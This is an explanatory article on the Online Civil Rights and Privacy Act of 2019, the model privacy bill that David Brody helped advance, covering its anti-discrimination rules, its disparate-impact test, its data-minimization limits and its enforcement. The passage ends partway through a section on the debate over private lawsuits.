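# David Brody and the Online Civil Rights and Privacy Act of 2019

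## What was the model bill, and what part did David Brody play in it?

The Online Civil Rights and Privacy Act of 2019 is a model federal privacy bill that two American advocacy organizations wrote and offered to Congress. Its first set of rules would forbid using personal information to shut people out of jobs, homes, loans and other opportunities because of race, sex, religion, disability or similar traits. It also includes the usual parts of a privacy law, such as rights to see and delete one's own data.

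The organizations released the draft on March 11, 2019. In a press release that day, Free Press (2019) presented it as model legislation for the debate in Congress on online privacy. A model bill has no legal force. It provides complete statutory language that a legislator can introduce as a whole or copy in part into another bill. One of the two organizations, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (Lawyers' Committee), was formed in 1963 at the request of President John F. Kennedy to involve private lawyers in the work against racial discrimination. The other, Free Press Action, is a nonpartisan group that campaigns for people's rights to connect and communicate.

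The United States had no comprehensive federal privacy law in 2019 and still had none in 2024, when Brody urged a House subcommittee to pass one (*Statement of David Brody*, 2024).

### Brody's part

No one's name appears in the bill, including Brody's. The press release quoted Kristen Clarke, then executive director of the Lawyers' Committee, and Gaurav Laroia, policy counsel at Free Press Action, but not Brody.

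The strongest evidence of Brody's part is *Privacy Rights Are Civil Rights*, a Free Press essay he signed with Laroia. Brody was then a lawyer and senior fellow at the Lawyers' Committee, where he worked on privacy and technology. The essay came out on March 14, three days after the bill, according to the publication list in the Lawyers' Committee's *Privacy Legislation and Regulation*. In it, they explained the bill's purpose and credited their organizations with drafting it.

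On a later web page, *Online Privacy Rights*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law credits the bill's text to Free Press Action and its own Digital Justice Initiative, which Brody launched in 2019, according to his Lawyers' Committee biography. It therefore seems very likely that Brody worked on the text itself. But no published record attributes a particular section to Brody, Laroia or anyone else, and the evidence establishes only that he co-wrote the explanatory essay.

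Before working on the model bill, Brody had helped write privacy rules for broadband providers at the Federal Communications Commission. In August 2018, he and Clarke had also published an early version of the bill's civil rights argument in The Hill, titled *It's time for an online Civil Rights Act*. The article was mostly about hate and harassment on social media, and it proposed extending the law on businesses open to the public to cover large online platforms. The model bill kept this proposal but shifted the focus to personal data.

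Brody later directed the Digital Justice Initiative, left it for a sabbatical and joined the board of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, according to a January announcement (EPIC, 2026). Laroia later advised a commissioner on privacy at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gaurav Laroia*.

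### The argument for the bill

Laroia and Brody observed that everything people do online produces data, and that companies can track all of it, however innocuous any one piece looks. Algorithms turn the data into profiles and use them to choose what each person sees. They accepted that many such uses are harmless or helpful, but worried that the same methods can steer job advertisements, housing, loan terms and messages about voting toward some groups and away from others. Congress wrote the laws against that kind of exclusion for physical businesses, decades before anyone bought advertising by profile. Laroia and Brody concluded that the old principles of equal opportunity should be extended to the handling of personal information.

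Brody's later testimony emphasized companies' ability to use what they know about people against them, whereas people often think of a privacy violation as a stranger learning something. He tied this concern to *NAACP v. Alabama*, the 1958 case in which the Supreme Court protected the civil rights group's membership lists from the state and called privacy indispensable to freedom of association. The precedent fits only partly, since it concerned a hostile government and the model bill mainly concerns companies.

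Two of the essay's examples have a traceable history. The first is Facebook. In March 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development was investigating whether the company let advertisers hide housing ads from people based on traits such as race and sex. Brody (2022) recounted in *Statement of David Brody* that Facebook agreed that month to change its ad targeting as part of a legal settlement, and that the department charged it with discrimination anyway on March 28. Both events came within days of the essay. The charge cited a map that let advertisers exclude an area by drawing a red line around it.

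Facebook chose to have the charge heard in federal court, which moved the matter to the Justice Department, according to RTTNews' *Meta, US Dept. of Justice Reach Settlement Over Discriminating Housing Ads*. The government sued the company, by then renamed Meta, on June 21, 2022, and a court approved a settlement six days later. Under the settlement, described in the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta stopped using a tool named Special Ad Audience for housing ads and developed a new system to reduce racial and other disparities in who receives them. In a later announcement, the department said court oversight would run through June 27, 2026, and quoted Kristen Clarke, who had left the Lawyers' Committee to head its Civil Rights Division.

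For their second example, mortgage lending, Laroia and Brody cited a University of California, Berkeley, study. It found that online lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers more and earned 11 to 17 percent higher profits on purchase loans to minorities. Brody cited the study again in 2022, this time for its finding that those borrowers paid an extra $250 million to $500 million a year. In 2024 he cited an analysis of more than two million mortgage applications by the news organization The Markup, which found that lenders' approval algorithms were 80 percent more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white ones. The Markup's figure measures loan rejections rather than loan prices, so it does not confirm or update the Berkeley figures.

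Both examples come from fields where federal law already banned discrimination. The Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and needed no new statute. The Facebook case is therefore better evidence that data can drive discrimination than that the law had no answer. It also gives some support to another complaint in Laroia and Brody's essay, that no law made companies disclose enough about their use of data for outsiders to find the practice that caused the harm.

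### The gaps in existing law

The case for new legislation is stronger outside housing and credit. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, color, religion or national origin in public accommodations (businesses open to the public, such as hotels, restaurants and theaters). Laroia and Brody pointed out that courts had applied Title II inconsistently to businesses that exist only online.

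Brody testified to Congress in 2024 that federal civil rights law would allow an online retailer to charge women higher prices or refuse to sell to Christians. He named no retailer that does either. His example rests on the limits of two statutes. Title II does not mention sex and does not cover most shops. Section 1981, which guarantees equal rights in making contracts, does cover shops, but it is a law about race. By Brody's account, it protects Jews and Arab Muslims but does not otherwise cover religion, and it does not cover sex.

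The illustration holds only for federal law. Clarke and Brody had noted in 2018 that public accommodation laws in several states, including California and New York, do apply to online businesses. Local law can also cover online conduct. Brody was a lead attorney for Taylor Dumpson, a student leader whose lawyers persuaded a court that online harassment had limited her access to a public accommodation, her university. According to Democracy Fund, they relied on a 1977 District of Columbia statute.

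Employment law has a narrower gap. Brody testified that a service could use a discriminatory algorithm to pick out workers for recruiters if the service did not meet the definition of an "employment agency" in Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers jobs.

Laroia and Brody argued that the Voting Rights Act of 1965 prohibits voter suppression by violence or intimidation but not by deception, such as a false message about when or where to vote. They considered deception the main way to disenfranchise people online, and cited the Senate Intelligence Committee's finding that foreign actors used commercial advertising tools to suppress the African American vote in 2016. The model bill would ban such deception when it is intentional and involves personal data.

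Much online discrimination is also unintentional. Lawyers say a practice has a disparate impact when it harms a protected group more than others, whatever the motive. Online pricing can have this effect. Laroia and Brody mentioned that Home Depot, Staples and Rosetta Stone had varied their online prices by the customer's location. Brody explained in his 2022 testimony that a pricing algorithm can consider how far the shopper lives from the company's store and from its competitors' stores. The formula doesn't include race, but segregation left many poor neighborhoods of color with few shops nearby, so their residents paid more.

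A private right of action and preemption also matter for how much the bill could have achieved. A private right of action lets a person sue over a violation without waiting for a government agency to act. Laroia and Brody considered it essential because marginalized communities have often had to go to court without an agency's help, and they noted that most civil rights laws contain one. Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Some state civil rights laws are stronger than the federal ones, and discrimination in housing or employment almost always involves personal information. Laroia and Brody therefore warned that a federal data law overriding state rules on personal information could weaken state civil rights law without mentioning it.

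### The bill's plan and scope

The bill has fifteen sections. Section 1 states the purposes and Section 2 the definitions. Sections 3 to 8 set rules for companies on discrimination, unfair processing, deceptive processing, individuals' rights over their data, transparency and security. Section 9 would let the FTC write regulations, and Section 10 covers enforcement. Section 11 would give the FTC more staff and a Bureau of Technology, and would revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised Congress on technical questions. Section 12 would require the FTC to report to Congress every two years on how the law was working. Six other federal departments and agencies would report at least every three years on discrimination through data in their own fields, from housing to services for veterans. The last three sections cover when the law would take effect (two years after enactment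 for most duties), how it would relate to other laws, and what would happen if a court struck down one part.

The bill itself is a better source for looking up sections than its official summary, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Section-by-Section Analysis and Explanation* (2019). The summary has two sections numbered 12, so it ends at 14 instead of 15. It also assigns the report on employment to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission instead of the Department of Labor.

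The scope of the rules depends on a few definitions. "Processing" means practically anything a company can do with personal information, from collecting it to making decisions with it, selling it or destroying it. "Personal information" is any information held by a covered entity that someone could reasonably link to a person living in the United States or to a personal device such as a phone, whether or not the company also holds the other data needed to make the link. The definition applies however the company got the information, and it includes inferences. Covering inferences is important in a law about profiling, because a guess about someone's religion based on their browsing falls under the same rules as an answer they typed into a form.

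Most employee data falls outside the definition because the bill excludes information that an employer processes within the scope of employment and in connection with a worker's employment status. Job applicants remain protected, so the bill covers hiring algorithms.

A "covered entity" is any person or business that processes more than a trivial amount of personal information in or affecting interstate commerce, along with companies under the same ownership or control. Federal, state, local and tribal governments are exempt, as are their contractors, but only for work they do directly on a government's behalf. The bill would therefore cover a shopping chain's use of face recognition but not a police department's own use of it.

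Small businesses get lighter treatment. To qualify, a business must stay within four limits at once:

- no more than 50 workers
- no more than $500 million in annual revenue
- personal information on no more than 100,000 individuals
- no more than one million monthly active users of its website, app or online service

It must also be independent of any covered entity and cannot be a service provider that processes data for one. Few firms with 50 workers would ever reach the revenue ceiling, so the limit on individuals would probably decide most cases. For example, a ten-person startup with records on 150,000 people would count as a large company.

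In 2018 Clarke and Brody suggested exempting small startups entirely from online public accommodation rules. The model bill is stricter. An incorporated small business that handles more than a trivial amount of data is still a covered entity and may not discriminate, though it would be exempt from the annual audits and reports and would have simpler privacy notices. Only an individual who trades in their own name and is below all four limits falls outside the definition of a covered entity.

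## How would the bill stop discrimination through personal data?

Section 3 would outlaw using personal information to discriminate in jobs, housing and similar opportunities, to discriminate among customers, or to deceive or threaten voters. Larger companies would also have to check their systems every year and stop violations they know about. The official two-sentence summary of the section from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law omits the rule on customers and the extra duties of larger companies.

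### What the bill would ban

Section 3(a) would bar anyone from using personal information to advertise, offer, sell or contract for housing, employment, credit, insurance or education in a way that discriminates, or that makes the opportunity unavailable, because of a protected characteristic. The rule would apply whether the characteristic is actual or perceived. For example, a lender would break the rule if its software wrongly guessed from a man's browsing that he was Muslim and he lost a loan offer as a result.

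Section 3(b) covers public accommodations. These include the businesses that Title II and the Americans with Disabilities Act already treat as such, plus any business that offers goods or services to the general public over the internet. The businesses could not use personal information to segregate customers, treat them worse or turn them away. Location-based pricing of the kind Brody described would fall under this section. The section would also forbid threatening or punishing people to keep them from using these rights, in language close to Title II's.

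The lists of protected characteristics differ between the two sections, and both are longer than the list in the Fair Housing Act:

| Characteristic | Fair Housing Act | Section 3(a) | Section 3(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, color, religion, national origin, sex, disability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ethnicity, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Familial status (having children at home) | Yes | Yes | No |
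| Biometric information, lawful source of income | No | Yes | No |

Under Section 3, an online store could therefore treat customers differently because they have children, but a landlord could not. Neither section lists age, even though age matters a great deal in job advertising. Section 3(a) also omits health care, so a patient would have to rely on the public accommodations rule, which covers hospitals and doctors' offices.

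Section 3(c) would protect every voter, not only those with certain listed characteristics. One part covers lies about voting procedure, such as when, where or how to vote and who is eligible, and false claims that someone has endorsed a candidate. The other covers deception, threats or coercion meant to stop people from voting, registering or lawfully supporting a candidate. Texting a false election date to a list of Latino voters would violate the section, but printing the same lie on a poster would not, because the poster involves no personal information.

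### How a disparate-impact claim would work

An employer that tells an advertising platform to show a job only to men is discriminating on purpose, and the instruction itself is the evidence. Most of the detail in Section 3(a) concerns disparate impact. The test, which also applies to public accommodations, has up to three steps:

1. The complainant proves that the processing causes a disparate impact on the basis of a protected characteristic.
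2. The respondent must then prove that the processing is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. A respondent who fails to prove this loses.
3. If the respondent succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that another policy or practice could serve the same interest with a less discriminatory effect.

In a hypothetical case, an employer advertises an engineering job on a social media platform without asking it to target men or women. The platform's software shows the ad to the people it predicts will click on it. The ad reaches 300 of 1,000 qualified men and 120 of 1,000 qualified women.

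The ad reaches 30 percent of qualified men and 12 percent of qualified women, so a qualified woman is only 40 percent as likely as a qualified man to see it. Chance is not a plausible explanation for this 18-percentage-point difference, because random variation in groups of this size would typically move it by about 2 points.

The bill sets no numerical threshold for the gap. Federal hiring guidelines from 1978 include the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a selection rate below 80 percent of the most successful group's rate is evidence of a disparate impact. By that standard, the ad would have to reach at least 240 of the women. A court applying the bill could use the rule but would not have to.

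To complete the first step, the complainant must also prove that the processing caused the gap in the numbers. The platform might answer that the women spent less time on its service that week. The complainant could respond by comparing men and women who spent the same amount of time on it.

If the complainant succeeds, the platform may argue that predicting clicks lets employers find applicants affordably. This is a legitimate interest, but the platform must prove that its method is necessary for it, which is harder than proving that the method is useful.

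If the court accepts the platform's argument, the complainant needs an alternative with a less discriminatory effect. The platform would lose if, for example, it had already tested a version that ignores people's past clicks on job ads and reaches 215 of the men and 205 of the women for the same price. The numbers would not have to be equal. Cases where the alternative costs more would be harder, because the bill does not specify how much extra cost a company must accept.

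### The machine learning presumption

A complainant normally has to identify which component of the processing causes the disparity. If the components cannot reasonably be separated, a court can analyze the processing as a whole. The bill presumes that the components of machine learning algorithms, which derive their rules from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, cannot reasonably be separated. A company could rebut the presumption by proving that they more likely than not can be.

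Because of the presumption, complainants in the example would not have to work out which of the platform's many inputs kept the ad from women, which even its engineers might struggle to do. Title VII has a similar exception for inseparable hiring processes, but the worker has to prove that the process is inseparable. Under the model bill, the company, which has the system and its records, would have to prove that the parts can be separated. Complainants would still have to prove that the system as a whole caused the gap. If the employer had also limited the ad to certain neighborhoods, the platform could try to show that this filter works separately from the algorithm, so that a court should examine each on its own.

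### How much comes from the Fair Housing Act

According to the official summary, Section 3 is based on the Fair Housing Act and similar civil rights laws. The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of a protected characteristic, and Sections 3(a) and 3(b) both use nearly the same phrase. The phrase is important because the Supreme Court relied on it in the 2015 case *Inclusive Communities* when it held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact.

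The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) set out the three-step test in a 2013 rule, and the test does not appear in the Act. The bill's wording on necessity is almost identical to HUD's. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* describes how unstable the rule has been since then. HUD tried to revise it in 2020, a court blocked the revision, and HUD restored the 2013 test in 2023. The model bill would have written the test into statute, where only Congress could change it.

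The 2015 ruling also required a strong causal connection between the policy and the disparity. The bill requires only that the processing "causes" the disparity, so courts would have to decide whether the connection must be equally strong.

### Duties to find and stop violations

Section 3(d) would create a duty to interrupt civil rights violations by others. Small businesses are exempt. A larger company would be liable if all five of these conditions hold:

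1. Someone violates one of the bans in Sections 3(a) to 3(c).
2. The company knows about the violation before or while it happens, or makes a conscious effort not to know.
3. The company is able to prevent or halt the violation, or to help materially in doing so.
4. The company neglects or refuses to act.
5. The violation causes an injury.

The wording of Section 3(d) resembles a provision of the Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871, which makes people liable if they know of certain conspiracies against civil rights and could help prevent them but don't. The knowledge requirement would limit the duty considerably. A platform that never noticed an employer's men-only ad would not be liable under Section 3(d). It could be liable if a researcher reported the ad, the platform left it up and a woman missed the chance to apply.

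The annual audit is meant to find problems that nobody has reported. Larger companies would have to determine whether their processing works as intended and whether it discriminates, analyze the risks to the public and take reasonable measures to reduce them. The text published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law requires companies to report the findings in a public annual privacy report, but does not require an outside auditor. An honest report of a disparity could give complainants the evidence they need for the first step of a lawsuit. This makes the audits more useful to the public but also gives companies a reason to audit less thoroughly.

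Section 3(f) would give the FTC two years to write rules against unfair or deceptive advertising, targeting, personalization and delivery. Any violation of the bans would count as unfair or deceptive, and the rules could also cover practices the bans don't. The FTC would have to consider the role of everyone involved, from advertisers and data brokers to phone makers. It would also have to consider predatory marketing aimed at people because of their age, criminal record, immigration status or health, none of which Section 3(a) protects. An ad for a costly loan aimed at recent immigrants could become illegal under the FTC's rules even if nobody could win a discrimination claim over it.

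Two exceptions allow companies to use sensitive data for purposes that the drafters wanted to encourage. A company may process personal information for legitimate internal testing to prevent discrimination. Without this exception, the platform in the example might hesitate to record users' sex, and then it could not measure the gap. A company may also advertise economic opportunities to underrepresented groups if the advertising is fair, non-deceptive and non-predatory. The employer could therefore buy additional ads aimed at women engineers.

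### Objections and replies

Critics of disparate-impact liability argue that it pushes companies toward quotas. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, issued in August 2026, says that balancing outcomes by race and other traits is the only reliable protection against such claims. It draws on Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote in 2009 that the law often requires employers to make decisions because of their racial outcomes, and that the government may not order others to discriminate, just as it may not discriminate itself.

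The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) argues that the liability instead helps automated systems find qualified people, such as strong job applicants, by discouraging outputs skewed by race and other traits. Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* adds that most algorithms are not designed to discriminate, so a rule based on intent would miss much of the harm. It cites a résumé-screening algorithm that Amazon abandoned in 2017 because it disproportionately rejected women. Free Press' advocacy arm helped write the bill, so Free Press is not a neutral source.

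The necessity defense should reduce the pressure toward quotas, but the lawyer Alison Somin, whom the FTC cites, argues that many employers act as if the defense gave them no real protection. This seems a serious problem for hiring. It is less serious for advertising, where balancing affects who hears about a job rather than who gets it.

Another objection is that the rule has no clear limits. The law professor Gail Heriot, also cited by the FTC, argues that nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact on some group. She offered $10,000 to the favorite charity of anyone who could find an exception in a real case, and had not had to pay. This criticism applies more strongly to the model bill than to older laws, because the bill covers more characteristics and almost every online business. If a company ran independent tests on a perfectly neutral system for all thirteen characteristics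 in Section 3(a), using the usual 5 percent significance level, it would have a nearly even chance of at least one false alarm.

State attorneys general took the opposite view of legal uncertainty when they opposed HUD's plan to drop its housing test. According to Orrick (2026), they argued in a letter that the existing standard provides clarity and reduces litigation, and that removing it would confuse housing providers. But landlords and lenders had used that test for years, and online retailers would have no such experience with the model bill.

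The FTC also criticizes the statistics. When investigators lack data on race, they often estimate it from surnames and addresses. Critics of this method point to high error rates for minorities. The bill's self-testing exception would help companies that have better data, but it wouldn't help outsiders who lack that data.

The Justice Department would keep a much narrower version of disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) holds that liability should reach only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and that an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The Justice Department says complainants must also trace the disparity to a specific practice and offer an equally effective alternative. Under these standards, the platform in the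 example would probably win at the second step, since predicting clicks is a rational way to sell ads. The machine learning presumption would also conflict with the requirement to identify a specific practice.

The cost of the audits is harder to judge because it would depend on the FTC's regulations. The burden could be heavy for a startup with few workers but too many records to count as a small business. The FTC could require less of such a company than of a large platform, but Section 3(e) does not guarantee this.

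Section 3 could also be challenged on free speech grounds, since it contains no exception for protected speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of prescription records in drug marketing, and advertisers could cite the case against limits on targeting. For job ads, *Pittsburgh Press* (1973) is more favorable to the bill, because the Court allowed a city to stop a newspaper from sorting help-wanted ads by sex. The Court also wrote in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Most of Section 3(c) targets such messages, but its rule on false endorsements goes further and would be easier to challenge.

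Platforms could also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which generally protects them from liability for what other people post. The model bill does not mention Section 230, and its Section 14 preserves rights under other federal laws. The defense would be strongest when the duty to interrupt concerns an advertiser's own words and weaker when the platform's software chooses the audience. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court denied this protection to a website that required users to state their sex and sexual orientation and then matched them by their answers.

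### Why a statute would differ from agency policy

In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission stopped investigating cases based solely on disparate impact, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for federally funded programs, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. HUD (2026) proposed in January to delete its test for disparate impact in housing and leave the question to the courts.

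The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did the same for lending in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued over the rule on October 29, Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

None of these actions repealed a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* notes that the Justice Department's opinion does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims. According to Smith's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026), fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing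 federal and state civil rights protections.

The model bill would also have explicitly authorized the FTC to bring disparate-impact claims, removing one of the agency's two reasons for abandoning them. In its announcement, the FTC argued that it lacked this authority and that Congress could have granted it explicitly if it had wanted to. Section 3 specifies sectors, protected groups and a test for justifying a practice, none of which appear in the law that gives the agency its general power over "unfair" practices.

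The bill would not resolve the FTC's other objection, that the theory is unconstitutional and harmful, because the Constitution limits Congress as well as agencies. A hostile FTC could also enforce the law weakly or delay the advertising rules. But the audit requirement would take effect after two years even without regulations, and people harmed by a violation could sue without the FTC's help.

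## How would the bill limit data use, and who could enforce it?

Section 4 would limit what data companies collect and what they do with it, because even a company that never discriminates can collect far more than it needs. Lawyers call this approach data minimization. Brody told Congress in 2022 that such limits also serve civil rights, because fraud and identity theft disproportionately harm Black and Brown communities, and thieves cannot steal data that companies never held.

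### The tests in Section 4

Under the text that the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published, a company would have to apply three tests before using personal information:

1. **Notice.** The use must be relevant to and necessary for a purpose in the company's privacy notice.
2. **Foreseeability.** If an ordinary person would not foresee the use, given the kind of company and the person's relationship with it, the company must also get "affirmative express consent."
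3. **Requested service.** If the use falls into one of seven sensitive categories, it is illegal unless the product, service or feature that the person requested requires it.

The seven categories are:

- biometric information, when a company uses it to identify, verify or track someone
- location data from a personal device that is more precise than a ZIP code or likely to reveal a home or workplace
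- information about children under 13, when a company gives it to third parties or uses it for targeted advertising
- the contents of communications and the names of the people communicating, when a company gives them to third parties
- personal information from a device's microphone, camera or other sensors
- health information
- information about a person's sexual life, including orientation and relationships

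These seven bans would apply even if a person consented. But Section 4 has exceptions to all three tests. A company could still process data when necessary to prevent fraud, security incidents or imminent danger, fix errors, test for discrimination or obey the law. Researchers could use data for studies in the public interest with informed consent, and the FTC could add other narrow exceptions. A company that relied on an exception could use the data only for the purpose that exception allowed.

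The fraud exception addresses part of a business objection to data minimization. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce warned in *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* (2026) that strict limits could hamper fraud prevention and identity checks. The model bill would allow both where they are necessary. But it has no exception for developing new products, and its repair exception covers only existing features.

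Section 4 would also forbid companies from charging people more or giving them worse service for using their rights under the law. Companies could not require people to take disputes to private arbitration, either. Without that rule, a company could use its terms of service to keep most customers out of court.

Anyone could petition the FTC to declare a practice unfair or deceptive. The FTC would have to restrict the practice if it found that it contributed to "material and unreasonable privacy risks." The FTC would consider, among other things, whether people with low incomes could realistically avoid the practice and whether companies could provide the service at a reasonable cost without it. The bill sets no deadline for the FTC to respond.

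### One app under the tests

A hypothetical running app maps each run, reads the runner's heart rate from a watch and asks for a phone number to send login codes. Its privacy notice lists fitness tracking, security and advertising as its purposes for using data.

| What the app does | Result under Section 4 |
|---|---|
| Maps a run using the phone's precise location | Legal, because the map requires it |
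| Sends login codes to the runner's phone number | Legal, because the notice lists security and the runner would expect it |
| Uses the same phone number to target ads | Probably legal only with express consent |
| Records the runner's location all day to sell ads | Illegal, even with consent |
| Sells heart-rate records to an insurer | Illegal, even with consent |
| Checks the location of a login to catch a thief | Legal if necessary to prevent fraud |

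The phone number example comes from Laroia and Brody's Free Press essay. They argued that people give companies information for a reason, and that a company should use it only for that reason unless those people say otherwise.

A harder case is an app that uses people's running times to choose their shoe ads. Running times probably fall outside the seven categories, and the notice lists advertising. The company would not need consent if an ordinary runner would expect shoe ads in a free running app.

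### Could a company write its own permission?

The notice test depends on a document the company writes itself. Section 7 weakens the test further, because the notice only has to describe the "general purposes" of processing. A company could list advertising, personalization and service improvement, then argue that almost anything it does is necessary for one of them.

The SECURE Data Act, a House Republican privacy bill, would limit collection to what is "adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary" for the purposes a company discloses, according to the clause quoted in EPIC's *America Needs a Strong Privacy Law. The SECURE Data Act Isn't It*. Caitriona Fitzgerald, EPIC's deputy director, argued in *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (2026) that this rule would encourage companies to list as many purposes as possible, as broadly as possible. She quoted Connecticut's attorney general, who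 called a similar rule in his state an "exploitable standard" and recommended Maryland's instead. Maryland limits collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide the specific product or service the consumer requested.

The model bill's notice test has the same weakness as Connecticut's rule. The foreseeability test corrects much of it, because a company could not make a surprising use foreseeable just by mentioning it in a notice. Foreseeability depends on the kind of company and its relationship with the person. Under Section 5 of the model bill, an accurate privacy notice also does not excuse an otherwise deceptive practice. The SECURE Data Act has a weaker check on secondary uses of data. According to Mayer Brown (2026), it allows uses reasonably necessary for, or compatible with, a disclosed purpose, so the company's own wording still matters greatly.

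But what people foresee depends on what companies already do. If most free apps track their users for advertising, a court might find that an ordinary person expects it, and the companies that made tracking common would then not need consent. For now, a court could infer from survey evidence that people do not foresee most profiling. The Leadership Conference (2026) cited a Pew survey in which 61 percent of respondents had little or no understanding of what companies do with their data.

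Companies would then have to ask for consent more often, and consent can be a weak protection. Fitzgerald described having to download a new app for every soccer league her eight-year-old joins, with no button to disagree with the terms. Republican Representative Cliff Bentz said at the same June 2026 hearing that he often scrolls quickly through policies and automatically clicks "yes," according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

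The model bill does not define "affirmative express consent" or settle whether a company may turn away people who refuse it. Section 5 would ban misleading interfaces that induce consent, which should cover some of the manipulative designs that Fitzgerald criticized. Laroia and Brody also wanted to stop companies from making people give up privacy rights for a service that doesn't need the data. A court might read the bans on retaliation and forced waivers as prohibiting this, but the drafters could have made it explicit.

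The seven categories are the best answer to the criticism, because a company couldn't make an unnecessary use legal by giving notice or getting consent. The model bill comes close to Maryland's rule for sensitive data, which allows only what is strictly necessary for the requested product or service. Still, a company could add features to justify collecting more data. For example, the running app could offer a map of nearby discounts and then track the location of everyone who turned on the map.

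The list also leaves out browsing history, purchases, income, race and religion. Section 3 would forbid companies from using this data to discriminate, but only the notice and foreseeability tests would limit how much of it they collect. Applying the requested-service test to all personal information would have closed most of this gap.

In 2022 Brody supported a standard closer to that, praising a House bill for limiting data to what companies need to provide the services people expect. He compared online services to cars, which drivers expect to be safe even if they don't understand the engine. But he still accepted that people could consent to other uses.

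### Individual rights, reports and data brokers

Section 6 would let people see their data and the names of third parties that received it, delete data connected with their accounts, move data to another service and ask a company to stop processing it. They could also dispute errors in data that companies use to decide who gets opportunities such as jobs or loans. Under Section 7, larger companies would publish annual privacy reports with a detailed list of their purposes for using data, and a senior officer would have to certify each report under oath. The FTC would create a public registry of data brokers, which disclose information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Larger brokers would have to register before processing personal information, and the FTC could suspend or revoke a registration for violations.

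Section 8 would require companies to secure their data and would make them partly responsible for what happens to it after they share it. A company would have to require recipients by contract to meet the same privacy and security obligations. Recipients could not pass the data on without the person's explicit consent, which would make personal data much harder to resell. A company that knew a business partner had broken the law would have to report the violation to the FTC promptly.

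### Who could enforce the rules

The FTC could enforce the whole law, including against telephone companies and nonprofits that are normally outside its jurisdiction. State attorneys general, or other agencies that states choose, could sue in federal court on behalf of residents. In civil cases, the Justice Department could enforce only Sections 3(a) to 3(d), which contain the bans related to discrimination and voting and the duty to interrupt violations. It therefore could not sue a company merely for collecting too much data.

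Individuals could sue over any violation, either for themselves alone or for the general public as well. Nonprofits could sue for themselves, their members or other people, so a civil rights group could bring a case for people who lack the money or time to sue.

Section 11 would let the FTC hire up to 500 more people: 100 for privacy, 150 for enforcement and 250 for the new Bureau of Technology. Congress would still have to provide the money.

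The Justice Department could also prosecute an officer who knowingly certified a false privacy report. The maximum penalty would be a $1 million fine or ten years in prison. Recklessly disregarding the truth or consciously trying to avoid learning it would count as knowledge. An officer who signed without checking that the required assessments were done could therefore face prosecution.

### What a violation could cost

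Suppose the running app's owner has $200 million in annual revenue and illegally sells the heart-rate records and precise locations of 1,000 runners. Under the bill, each provision broken for each person is a separate violation. The company has broken two provisions, so it has committed 2,000 violations. At $16,500 each, these come to $33 million.

In a private suit, a court could add punitive damages of up to 4 percent of annual revenue, which is $8 million for this company, for a total of $41 million plus attorneys' fees. The bill would also let a court award three times the runners' actual losses if that came to more than $33 million, which would require average losses above $11,000 each. In a government suit, the maximum civil penalty would be the greater of $16,500 per violation and 4 percent of revenue, which for this company would again be $33 million.

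Courts could award less, and would have to consider the number of people affected, the severity of the violation and the company's size and revenue. They would need this discretion in large cases. If the app had sold the records of 100,000 runners, the same calculation would give $3.3 billion, more than 16 years of the company's revenue.

The amounts are high for privacy law. Mark Brennan, a lawyer writing for the US Chamber Institute for Legal Reform, noted in *Ill-Suited* (2019) that California's privacy law allows consumers $100 to $750 per incident after certain data breaches. The maximum for one incident affecting 1,000 people would be $750,000.

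### The dispute over private suits

Brennan argued that private lawsuits mostly enrich lawyers. In class actions under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts automated calls and texts, he found that only 4 to 8 percent of eligible people typically claimed a share of the settlement. Lawyers routinely received 25 to 30 percent of the fund. One settlement offered people a $15 voucher or $4 in cash. He also argued that courts in different districts produce inconsistent rules, while agencies have the expertise to balance privacy against innovation. Crenshaw said in 2026 that lawyers had filed more than 4,000 suits applying wiretapping laws to routine website tools such as cookies.

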